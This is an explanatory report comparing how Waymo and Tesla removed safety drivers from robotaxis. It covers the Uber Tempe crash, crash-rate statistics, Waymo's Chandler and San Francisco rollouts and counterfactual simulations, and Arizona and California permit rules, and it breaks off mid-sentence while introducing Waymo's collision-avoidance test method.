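# Removing safety drivers from robotaxis: Waymo and Tesla compared

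## What a safety driver does and what evidence can justify removing one

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Companies that develop one normally begin with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the car and can take over at any moment. Later they decide the car may carry passengers with that seat empty. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It started running cars without safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017 and has since expanded to San Francisco and more than a dozen other metropolitan areas. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat and began giving rides without one in 2026. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, removed its safety drivers in San Francisco and later put them back.

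Each company was judging its automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. How good that judgment can be depends on what the person in the seat had been contributing, which is hard to measure.

### The job, and how it goes wrong

Safety drivers spend most of a shift supervising the car rather than driving it. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo's safety drivers leave the route, path and controls to the system, and watch it and the surrounding traffic so that they can step in if a conflict develops. Any switch from automated driving to the person counts as a disengagement, but only a tiny fraction of disengagements are related to safety.

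When Uber tested its own automated cars, it trained its operators for at least three weeks. They practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians, and learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported these details after examining how the arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018.

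That night an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, emergency braking could only have made the crash less severe. The system was designed not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

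The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. A few months earlier, Uber had removed the second employee from each car, which let it put more test cars on the road. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again, added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

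Waymo has treated the same weakness as a fatigue problem. *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, proposes ways to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue during road tests. According to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), the measures include driver-facing cameras, frequent breaks, self-assessments before, during and after a shift, and small tasks to do in the car. How good a safeguard a safety driver is therefore depends on the employer and the hour of the shift.

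### Moving the person out of the driver's seat

A company can remove a safety driver in stages by moving the person to a different position each time. With each move, the person can do less.

What an employee in the front passenger seat can do depends largely on the controls within reach. Uber's second employee originally sat there with a laptop, annotating unusual events, and after the Tempe crash also served as a second observer. Tesla's safety monitor can stop the car but has no steering wheel or pedals. Stopping deals with many hazards, but not with a driver who is about to hit the car from behind. Such collisions made up 14 of the 18 contacts that actually took place in Waymo's Phoenix data for 2019 and 2020.

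An employee in the back seat can observe the trip but cannot grab the wheel or press the brake pedal. When Waymo (2017) announced that some of its cars were driving on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, an employee still rode in the second row, according to the Australian motoring site carsales. Staff in a chase car, which follows the robotaxi, can help or intervene, but they see the road from behind it and have to act from another vehicle.

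A remote worker can either drive the car, by steering it and setting its speed, or assist it, by giving advice while it drives itself. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) write in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo's remote staff only assist. They can answer a query or direct the car to pull over, but the system does not depend on them for anything urgent. The line between assisting and driving is open to dispute. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a remote worker who supplies the color of a traffic light is filling a driving role.

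### What the car must do alone

SAE International, an engineering association, maintains the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise constantly and correct it as needed, according to a chart in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021). At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver, according to *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language version of the scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

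A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, without human help. If the steering motor fails, a person at the wheel can steer by hand, but a car without one needs a backup motor. Waymo therefore specified duplicate steering and braking actuators and a second computer that can stop the car, as Webb and colleagues describe. The low-level computers apply the brakes after a total failure. If the failure is milder, the car drives on to a suitable place, such as a side street, and parks.

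Avoiding crashes is the system's job as well as the safety driver's. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes it among the functions of any automated driving system from Level 3 up. Uber relied on the operator of its test car in Tempe for part of that work.

A Level 4 system has to manage all this only inside its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours it was designed for. In 2020 Waymo's domain near Phoenix included roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, day and night, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms. Evidence from one domain does not automatically apply to another. Webb and colleagues note that the same car may need a different analysis for residential streets at 25 mph than for roads with a mix of speeds. A company therefore has to decide whether to remove the safety driver each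 time it expands its domain.

### A record that belongs to two drivers

When a safety driver can intervene, the crash record reflects the car and the person together, so it does not directly show how the car would do alone. Schwall and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, acknowledged this when they published the company's Phoenix data. They counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects in 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without. They added 29 contacts from counterfactual simulation, which uses a computer to reconstruct what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The actual contacts made up about 38% of the combined total.

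Uber's record before Tempe shows how reassuring the combined figures for software and operator can be. From September 2016 until the fatal crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. None was a collision with a pedestrian. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Yet the software did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk who might intend to cross the road. Attentive operators had probably been preventing the crashes this flaw would have caused, so the crash record did not reveal it.

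A safety driver can also make the car's crash record look worse. One of Uber's 37 incidents began when an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. Counting takeovers instead of crashes doesn't solve this, because people take over for many reasons. In Waymo's simulations, the car would have hit nothing in more than 99.9% of disengagements if it had kept driving itself.

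### The evidence a company can offer

Six kinds of evidence come up in the decisions of Waymo, Tesla and Cruise:

- Supervised miles on public roads expose the system to real traffic, with the safety driver's help mixed into the results.
- Simulation runs the software through thousands of recorded or invented situations, and is only as good as its model of how other road users react.
- Staged tests on a closed course let engineers create hazards that would be rare or dangerous on the street, and check that the real car brakes as the simulated one does.
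- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
- In an outside audit someone other than the company checks a claim or a process, though often a narrow one, such as the remote assistance program for which Waymo reports a third-party audit.
- Crash rates after removal describe the car without a safety driver, but they exist only once the public has taken the risk.

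Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to justify removing a safety driver. Webb and colleagues found no accepted answer to "how safe is safe enough?" and considered a test like the one for a new driver's license too low a bar, since it covers neither imminent crashes nor vehicle failures. Waymo's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Its staff weigh the results of all their methods, most thoroughly before removing a safety driver, and senior-level safety issues go to a board of the company's own executives.

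In the period the NTSB studied, companies could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for testing automated cars. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona have experts review a company's application before granting a permit.

### How many miles without a crash are enough

Crash rates are the most direct evidence, but the worst crashes are rare, so a record without any can be weak evidence of safety. The statistical "rule of three" estimates how high the true rate could still be. If a car crashes at a true rate of r per mile and its crashes are independent, the chance that it drives n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a car drives n miles without a crash, we can rule out a crash rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

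In Atlanta, for example, Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo estimates that its human benchmark, the rate of such crashes among human drivers on comparable roads, is one per 4.5 million miles, or about 1.2 over the same distance. But a driver with exactly that rate would have about a 30% chance of driving 5.4 million miles without such a crash. By the rule of three, the Atlanta record excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.56 per million miles, which is two and a half times the benchmark.

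To show a serious-crash rate below the human one, Waymo would need to drive about 13.5 million miles without a serious crash. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to Waymo's benchmark of one such crash per 4.5 million miles, and is not Waymo's own. If one serious crash occurred, the requirement would rise to about 21 million miles.

By the end of June, the Atlanta total had reached 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crash, but that was still too few miles for a statistically significant result. Waymo had claimed statistical significance in Atlanta only for crashes that set off an airbag or caused any reported injury, which are more common and so can be assessed much sooner.

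The distance also depends on the city, because human crash rates vary by city. The table applies the same rule to Waymo's published benchmarks for surface streets, which are weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most.

| City | Human drivers' serious-injury crashes per million miles | Miles without such a crash needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 8 million |
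| Atlanta | 0.22 | 14 million |
| Austin | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20 million |
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million |

In a city with safer human drivers, a robotaxi has to drive more miles before anyone can tell that it is safer than they are. Combining data from different cities helps, and Waymo's combined record without a driver reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. But the combined data mixes places and software versions, so the result is an average across systems, some of which Waymo has since replaced. Fatal crashes are rarer than other crashes, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of them alone.

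A company removing its safety drivers for the first time has far fewer miles than these to use as evidence. Through September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles, nearly all with a person at the wheel, and only 74,000 with no one there. By the rule of three, 74,000 miles without a serious crash would rule out only rates above about 40 per million miles, roughly 400 times the current benchmark for Phoenix.

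## Waymo in Chandler, 2017 to 2020

Waymo drove most of those 74,000 miles in and around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It removed the safety driver first from test drives, then from some rides for selected customers, and eventually from a service open to anyone. Almost three years passed between the first announcement and the public opening.

### From test drives to a public service

Before Chandler, Waymo had run a car without a safety driver in Austin, Texas. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through the city in a small prototype called Firefly, which had a top speed of 25 mph (Waymo, 2020). In Chandler, where testing began in 2016, the company used a full-size minivan, the Chrysler Pacifica, on faster roads. In April 2017 Waymo started its early rider program, which let volunteers from the Phoenix area use the vans for everyday trips with a safety driver on board.

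On October 19, 2017, Waymo began test drives in Chandler with the driver's seat empty. In *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers*, Krisher (2017) reported for the Associated Press that an employee sat in the back. Like any passenger, the employee could press a button to stop the van. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced the change on November 7 at a conference in Portugal.

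News reports disagreed about how many Waymo minivans were driving without a test driver. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the number in Chandler at about 100. But Waymo would not tell the AP how many vans were taking part, and Krisher gave 100 as the size of its whole Phoenix fleet. Randazzo, in *Waymo self-driving cars in Arizona now truly driverless*, wrote that Waymo was removing the driver for "some trips". The figure of 100 is probably the size of the fleet, not the number of vans with an empty driver's seat.

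It is also unclear whether staffed vans followed the ones with nobody at the wheel. Neither Krisher nor Korosec mentioned chase cars, which Tesla later used, but that does not rule them out. In its October 2017 safety report, Waymo said only that it could send staff to the scene after a collision.

The first outside passengers came a few months later. In March 2018, *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018) reported that a small number of early riders could travel with nobody behind the wheel. But when Waymo launched its paid service, Waymo One, that December, it kept safety drivers in the vans.

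In 2019 Waymo emailed its riders that the app would notify them if a van without a safety driver was on its way. Krafcik called these trips "rider only". According to Digital Trends' *Waymo is now running autonomous car trips without backup drivers*, the passengers had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the vast majority of rides still had a safety driver. By early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, had nobody in the driver's seat.

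On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened the rider-only service to the public, starting with existing Waymo One customers. They could now bring friends and talk about their rides. At first, every ride was rider-only. Waymo planned to bring back rides with safety drivers later that year, after fitting barriers between the front row and the passengers for hygiene. Those rides would add capacity and cover a larger area.

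### Why it took three years

In November 2017 Krafcik said Waymo was confident that its system could handle all situations on public roads without human intervention, the AP reported. He expected volunteers to be riding within a "few months", which proved right. Consumer Reports' *Waymo rolls out driverless vans in Arizona* noted that Waymo gave no firm timetable for a general ride-hailing service. When the paid service started thirteen months later, every car had a person in the driver's seat.

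Waymo's early driverless operation was limited. The company drove 74,000 driverless miles through September 2020, 65,000 of them in the Phoenix area from January 2019 onward. It therefore drove at most 9,000 driverless miles before 2019, including the tests Krafcik announced in Lisbon and the first volunteer rides. By comparison, an average licensed American drives about 12,000 miles a year, according to a conversion Schwall and colleagues used.

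Waymo still drove few miles without safety drivers after 2018. The 65,000 miles come to about 3,100 a month, while its vans with safety drivers averaged about 500,000 a month in the same area in 2019. In an application for driverless operation, Waymo described the vans with test drivers as a separate fleet.

Waymo's explanation, published in 2020, is a policy it calls "purposeful gradualism", under which a driverless operation starts with a small area and few trips, and grows as the system performs as expected. The service area did grow slowly. In 2017 Waymo intended to expand from a small zone to 100 square miles and eventually to the whole Phoenix region, about 600 square miles. In December 2019 the area was still about 100 square miles, according to a passenger's account in techyes' *Waymo fully driverless car self driving ride hail service phoenix arizona* (2019).

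It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from weaknesses in the driving. The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* (2018) described what observers saw Waymo's vans do around Phoenix. One van stopped short of an intersection on a green light as another car skidded through the red. A second van gave up a freeway merge because another driver was aggressive. Waymo would not say whether the software or the safety driver had acted in these cases.

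### What Arizona required

Arizona left the decision to the company. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits or licensing for automated cars. They needed the same registration as any other vehicle.

Governor Doug Ducey's August 2015 executive order required a licensed driver, authorized by the company, to "monitor and operate" a test vehicle, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Waymo's first tests without a safety driver had an employee aboard, but not in the driver's seat.

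The order also created an oversight committee. Its chair, Matthew Clark, spoke to Canadian senators on September 27, 2017, three weeks before Waymo began testing with no one in the driver's seat. According to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2017), he said that Arizona had not yet seen a vehicle tested without a driver in front, "ready to engage when necessary". He said the state would consider requests to remove that person and called the matter "a point of discussion". In *Governor's office*, a report by the Phoenix television station ABC15, the transportation department said that the oversight committee's members kept talking but did not formally meet. The governor's office said the committee had fulfilled its purpose of advising on how to advance testing.

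Ducey issued his first rules for driverless cars on March 1, 2018, more than four months after Waymo's first driverless test. Randazzo (2018) pointed out in *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* that Waymo was already running vans without drivers. The new order required companies to send the transportation department a written statement that their vehicles met the state's requirements. If the automated driving system failed, the car had to stop or reach another safe condition. Arizona could suspend or revoke permission if a company broke the law.

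The legislature wrote much of this order into state law in 2021. Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver* lists what a company must now declare about its vehicle:

- It complies with federal standards, where federal law requires this.
- It will reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails.
- It can obey traffic laws, and whoever signs the statement may receive the ticket if it does not.
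- It has a title, registration and insurance.

The company must also file a plan for how police should deal with the car. If the company does not submit these documents, the department can immediately order the car off the road.

Arizona's list does not include a crash rate, test results or an outside review. The state can act against a company that fails to file the paperwork or breaks traffic law, but nobody has to judge whether the evidence justifies removing the safety driver. Federal rules did not require that judgment either. Fiat Chrysler certified that the minivans it sold to Waymo met federal vehicle standards, but as late as October 2020 NHTSA had not proposed standards for the safety of automated driving systems. In practice, only Waymo could have stopped the first removal of a safety driver before it happened.

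### What Waymo published before the first removal

The main public evidence in October 2017 was Waymo's 43-page safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017). It followed the outline of voluntary federal guidance, which listed 12 safety topics for companies to address.

The report explains why Waymo wanted no driver at all. In 2012 the company tested a system that drove by itself in one freeway lane but needed a person ready to take over at any moment. The people in these tests trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take control safely. Waymo concluded that handing control back to a person was a hazard.

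Most of the report describes tests. By then Waymo had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads in more than 20 cities. It also had a 91-acre closed course in California called Castle, where staff staged rare events such as people jumping out of roadside portable toilets. Engineers had used the course to build more than 20,000 scenarios for simulation. On a typical large run, up to 25,000 virtual cars drove as many as 8 million miles in a day.

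The report uses a left turn in Mesa, Arizona, to show how a road test becomes a simulation. Drivers there face a flashing yellow arrow and have to find a gap in oncoming traffic. Engineers rebuilt the intersection virtually and had each new version of the software attempt the turn. They then varied the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and added pedestrians or motorcyclists. This process, which Waymo calls "fuzzing", yields thousands of variations of one encounter.

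Waymo also listed the backup systems that would have to replace a person at the controls. Besides the duplicate steering, brakes and computer, the vans had independent power supplies, two systems for tracking their own position, and a separate collision-avoidance system that could slow or stop the van if the main software missed something in its path.

These facts are relevant to removing a safety driver, but they describe effort and design. The report's main text gives no crash rate, no count of collisions that safety drivers had prevented, and no level of performance that the system had to reach. Waymo wrote that it had evaluated the system comprehensively before permitting driverless operation, but it did not publish the evaluation. An Ars Technica article copied on dotat.at called the report "fundamentally a marketing document rather than a technical one".

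Waymo updated its safety report in September 2020, shortly before opening to the public. By then, according to the *Safety Report* (2020), its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 15 billion in simulation. Waymo released more detailed evidence later in October, after the opening, with *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). This included one paper on how the company decides that a system is ready and another with data from Phoenix. Waymo said it had applied these methods before the opening, but outsiders could not read about the assessment until the public was already riding.

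### How Waymo decided the system was ready

The first paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, divides the work into three layers.

The hardware layer consists of the vehicle, its steering and brakes, the sensors and the computers. Engineers set requirements for each part, check that the part meets them, and then check that it works in the complete car. Many of the requirements depend on the operating domain. For example, a car that drives at highway speed has to detect objects farther ahead than one that stays on residential streets.

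The behavior layer is the driving software. It is harder to test because other people on the road can do an unlimited number of things. Waymo judges the software on whether it avoids crashes, completes trips without a driver and follows the rules of the road. The company uses several methods for this:

- In hazard analysis, engineers look for dangerous combinations early in the design, including cases in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly.
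- In scenario tests, the software faces thousands of situations in which only immediate braking or steering will prevent a crash. Waymo compares the result with a simulated reference driver, whose reaction time and braking come from recordings of real people.
- In simulated deployments, Waymo estimates how the system would do if it went driverless in a particular domain. Engineers either rerun old drives with new software, which gives them a great many miles quickly, or use current drives with a safety driver and simulate only what would have followed each takeover.

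The operations layer covers running the fleet. One program checks for risks before new software goes onto the road, and another collects reports of problems afterward from employees, riders and the public. Engineers on call around the clock can take part or all of the fleet out of service.

Waymo decides on a release using performance criteria set for the domain, the type of service and the vehicle. Most are rates, such as expected collisions over a given distance. Waymo gives the most weight to the most severe events, particularly those that would injure pedestrians or cyclists. This weighting makes sense because a system could have few collisions and still be unacceptable if a large share of them were deadly. Waymo compares some of these rates with a human benchmark based on what it calls a nominal safe driver. It rejected a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers, a test its system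 would pass too easily.

Staff assess each criterion separately, then use engineering judgment to reach an overall conclusion, so meeting every criterion does not automatically settle whether the system is ready. The Waymo Safety Board, made up of executives from the company's safety, engineering and product teams, resolves difficult questions and approves new safety activities. If Waymo has not established that the system is ready, it delays the step.

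After a release, Waymo compares its cars' actual performance with the predictions used to approve it. Waymo owns and controls the fleet, so it can start with a few cars and stop them if the predictions were wrong. A carmaker has less control over cars it has already sold to thousands of customers. But starting with a few cars works best as a safeguard against faults that are frequent enough to appear in a small operation.

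### What would have happened without the safety driver

The second paper is the one by Schwall and colleagues. Its central method is counterfactual simulation, which Waymo used to estimate the crashes its safety drivers had prevented. It works in four steps:

1. **Replay the car.** The simulation starts at the moment of the takeover, with the van's recorded position, direction, speed and acceleration. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data into the driving software and calculates where the van would have gone over the next few seconds.
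2. **Look for overlaps.** The simulation compares the van's new path with the recorded positions of everyone else. If the van and another road user would have occupied the same space at the same time, a collision is possible.
3. **Model the reaction.** The other person might have braked or swerved had the van behaved differently. Waymo therefore replaces that person's recorded movement with the output of a model of human collision avoidance, which allows for reaction time and for the limits of braking and steering. Truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own model.
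4. **Grade the severity.** If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the risk of injury from what the van hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose a van starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the car behind never brakes. In the replay without the takeover, the van slows down and the recorded car behind appears to drive into it. A real driver would probably have noticed the van slowing and braked too.

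Sometimes the modelers have to assume that the other driver would not have reacted. In one case, a car driving on the wrong side of the road late at night came toward a Waymo van. The simulated van braked to a stop in its lane. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have continued on the same path, so in the simulation the car hit the stationary van at 29 mph.

Waymo ran each replay with the software the van was using at the time. Engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so a newer version might have done better, but testing it on the same events would have overstated its performance. This choice limits the results, which mainly describe the 2019 software and not the version that was carrying the public in October 2020.

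### The Phoenix results

Waymo included every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped van, from its 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019 and its 65,000 driverless miles. It left out supervised miles from 2020 because the pandemic had changed traffic.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Possible injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 9 |
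| Possible injury, airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 47 |

In two of the simulated contacts, the car also made real contact with something even though the safety driver had taken over. The simulation indicated a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover, and Waymo counted that outcome.

No van left the road or hit a fixed object, in reality or in simulation. Together with rollovers, such crashes account for 27% of deaths on comparable American roads. No van ran into a pedestrian or cyclist either, although three pedestrians or cyclists ran into a stopped van. Only one van rear-ended another vehicle, in simulation and at 1 mph, after a driver cut in front of the van and braked hard for no apparent reason.

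In nearly all of the 47 cases, another person had broken a rule or made a mistake, including all eight in the most severe group, where drivers ran a red light, ignored a stop sign or failed to yield. Schwall and colleagues rightly caution that a vehicle with the right of way may still have been able to avoid a collision. In five of the eight, a safety driver had taken over and either avoided the crash or made it milder, and so appears to have handled the danger better than the software would have.

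This difference is clearest in collisions at an angle, such as those at intersections, where 14 of the 15 occurred only in simulation. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 really happened, since a person at the wheel can do little about being hit from behind. Most of these were at low speed. Without the simulations, the Phoenix record would have consisted mostly of minor bumps and left out the more dangerous crashes that safety drivers appear to have prevented.

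The van's own driving may also have contributed to some of the simulated crashes. In four, it slowed for a right turn where lanes were merging or splitting, and another driver tried to pass on the right. The van was signaling but evidently confused the drivers behind it. Waymo acknowledged a similar problem in the three cases with pedestrians and cyclists, where the van may have stopped in a way they did not expect.

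The safety drivers' performance is not a fair measure of how ordinary motorists drive, because Waymo picked people with good records and trained them in defensive driving, and their only task was to watch for trouble. Software that performs worse than these safety drivers could still be better than an average driver.

### How much the evidence could show

Waymo offered these results as one part of its case and acknowledged many of their weaknesses. Schwall and colleagues wrote that a simulation can predict what could have happened, but not exactly what would have. Some simulated crashes might never have occurred. In other cases, the simulated driver of the other vehicle braked in time, but a real driver might have been looking at a phone.

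Small errors of this kind matter because contact was so rare. The 27 disengagements that led to contact only in simulation were fewer than 0.1% of all disengagements, so Waymo must have examined more than 27,000. If its models wrongly predicted a safe outcome in one case out of a thousand, the true number of such contacts would be about twice as high.

Outsiders could not check for such errors because Waymo's behavior models are proprietary, although Waymo built them on published research and calibrated them with data from real crashes and near-crashes. For simplicity, Waymo also assumed a single reaction to each situation in the published results, although it knows that people vary. Modeling a range of reactions would have given each event a probability of ending in a crash and shown how much the total of 29 depends on the assumptions. Waymo invited other researchers to review the events,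 and they can use its descriptions and diagrams to question individual cases but not to rerun the simulations.

Waymo called its release criteria conservative but did not publish the thresholds, or the specific scenarios and metrics of its collision-avoidance tests. The criteria differ by domain and involve judgment, which are reasons not to publish a single number. Still, a reader cannot tell from the paper how safe the system had to be before Waymo opened the service, or by what margin it passed.

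Waymo also said its collision rates compared favorably with those of human drivers in studies that record ordinary driving, but it gave no figures. It explained that valid comparisons are very difficult because police and insurance statistics omit most of the trivial contacts Waymo counted, and few studies cover the same mix of roads. These are good reasons for caution, but without figures others cannot check the claim.

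Schwall and colleagues conceded that even 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often the worst crashes occur. Waymo relied on simulation and closed-course tests to assess those crashes, so the most important part of its safety case rested on evidence that outsiders were least able to inspect. The simulations also stopped at the first impact. In police data from similar roads, the first impact is the most severe in 95% of fatal collisions between vehicles, so this method misses only a small part of the risk.

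The driverless miles were also too few to show much about safety. In September 2020, weeks before the public opening, a driver hit a Waymo van from behind as the van was slowing for traffic or a signal, and the other vehicle's airbag deployed. It was the only collision in the 65,000 driverless miles. The supervised data had one contact, real or simulated, about every 130,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about a 39% chance of at least one contact in 65,000 miles, so the collision does not suggest that the vans did worse without a safety driver. But the data would also fit a much better or much worse system. If contacts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the driverless rate is about 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles.

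The low mileage also meant that Waymo exposed few people to a system whose crash rate it could not yet measure directly, which is the best argument for the slow rollout. The evidence from Chandler is still not sufficient for other places. Discover's *Waymo reveals every collision involving its self-driving cars in Phoenix* observed that Phoenix is a sprawling city laid out largely for cars, and that its streets have little in common with those of older cities.

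Waymo later published a more useful count, covering its first million rider-only miles. Its cars had 20 contacts in that distance, with no reported injuries. Two contacts were serious enough to compare with a national database of crashes in which police filed a report and at least one vehicle needed a tow.

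## Waymo in San Francisco, 2021 to 2023

San Francisco has denser streets than Chandler, and California, unlike Arizona, required companies to apply for a permit before removing safety drivers. Waymo began a paid service without safety drivers two years after its first public rides in the city.

### From supervised rides to paid driverless ones

In August 2021 Waymo began offering rides in San Francisco to selected members of the public, with a safety driver in every car. In March 2022 it started rider-only trips for its own employees. After the state gave its approval in November 2022, selected members of the public could also take these trips, free of charge.

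The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Waymo's deployment permit on September 30, 2021, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The letter also lists approvals by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, in July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023. It appears to swap the dates of two permits. Read literally, it dates the permit for free driverless rides to February 2022 and the one for paid rides with a safety driver to November 2022, but the commission allowed the paid rides first.

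Waymo applied for the last permit, for paid rides without a safety driver, on December 12, 2022. The commission approved it on August 10, 2023, together with a similar permit for Cruise. Until then, Waymo could carry passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour, but could charge them only if a safety driver was in the car (CPUC, 2023). Waymo was already giving free rides without safety drivers, so the vote decided whether it could charge for them, and therefore how large the driverless service was likely to become.

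### Two agencies and their permits

The DMV decides whether an automated car may use public roads, and the commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

| Permit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | Automated driving with a qualified test driver in the driver's seat |
| DMV, driverless testing | Test drives with that seat empty |
| DMV, deployment | Driving outside a test program |
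| Commission, pilot (with or without a safety driver) | Free rides for the public |
| Commission, deployment (with or without a safety driver) | Paid rides, which separate parties may share |

To get a testing permit, a company had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04*). To deploy a vehicle, it had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). It also had to submit a plan for dealing with the police and, if the car needed no driver, certify that a remote operator could communicate with it. The DMV could refuse or revoke a permit, which gave it more power than Arizona's transportation department had, but the rules left the main judgment about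 safety to the company.

The commission required a DMV deployment permit before it would consider paid driverless service. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, lists the other main documents:

- a statement that a representative car had operated in California for at least 30 days since the DMV issued its permit, with a map and description of the operating domain
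- a plan for telling passengers that the car has no driver and letting them decline the ride
- a passenger safety plan, covering matters such as finding the right car, getting help during a trip and dealing with hostile people inside or outside it.

Commission staff checked that the application was complete and that the passenger safety plan was reasonable. They did not test the car, and the commission had set no maximum crash rate to compare it against. The DMV was responsible for judging whether the car could drive safely, so the commission in effect relied on the DMV's approval. The DMV, under its rules, relied heavily on the company's certification.

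The public could comment on Waymo's application, and the commissioners voted on it. Later changes get less scrutiny. According to a CPUC letter (2024), if a company changes its service in a way that materially affects its passenger safety plan, staff can approve the revised plan without a vote. Waymo used this procedure in January 2026 for an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento.

### What the DMV changed in 2026

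The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a company to complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can apply to test without one. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before the company can apply to deploy driverless cars. Both totals apply to ordinary cars and must be driven on roads throughout the intended operating domain. To expand a permit's domain later, a company generally needs 25,000 more miles.

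Meeting these minimums shows that a company has some experience in a place, but they are far too low to measure the rate of serious crashes. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would exclude only rates above 60 per million miles, about 150 times the human benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo had driven more than 50,000 miles near Phoenix without a safety driver before it opened that service to the public in 2020, so a similar minimum in Arizona would not have delayed the opening.

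An applicant for deployment must also describe its safety case, including the evidence on hardware and software failures, driving behavior, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may choose to consult outside experts when it reviews the case. The safety case must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as the law firm Covington & Burling points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

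### How a crash becomes a test

None of these minimums applied when Waymo removed its safety drivers in San Francisco. The company's most detailed public evidence from that period is a test of how its car responds to other people's mistakes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by Waymo employees, explains the method and reports results for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Waymo was already running driverless cars in both places when they wrote it.

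The test covers emergencies that someone else starts. Another driver runs a red light, for example, or a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, and the car has to brake or swerve immediately. Waymo builds the scenarios in four steps:

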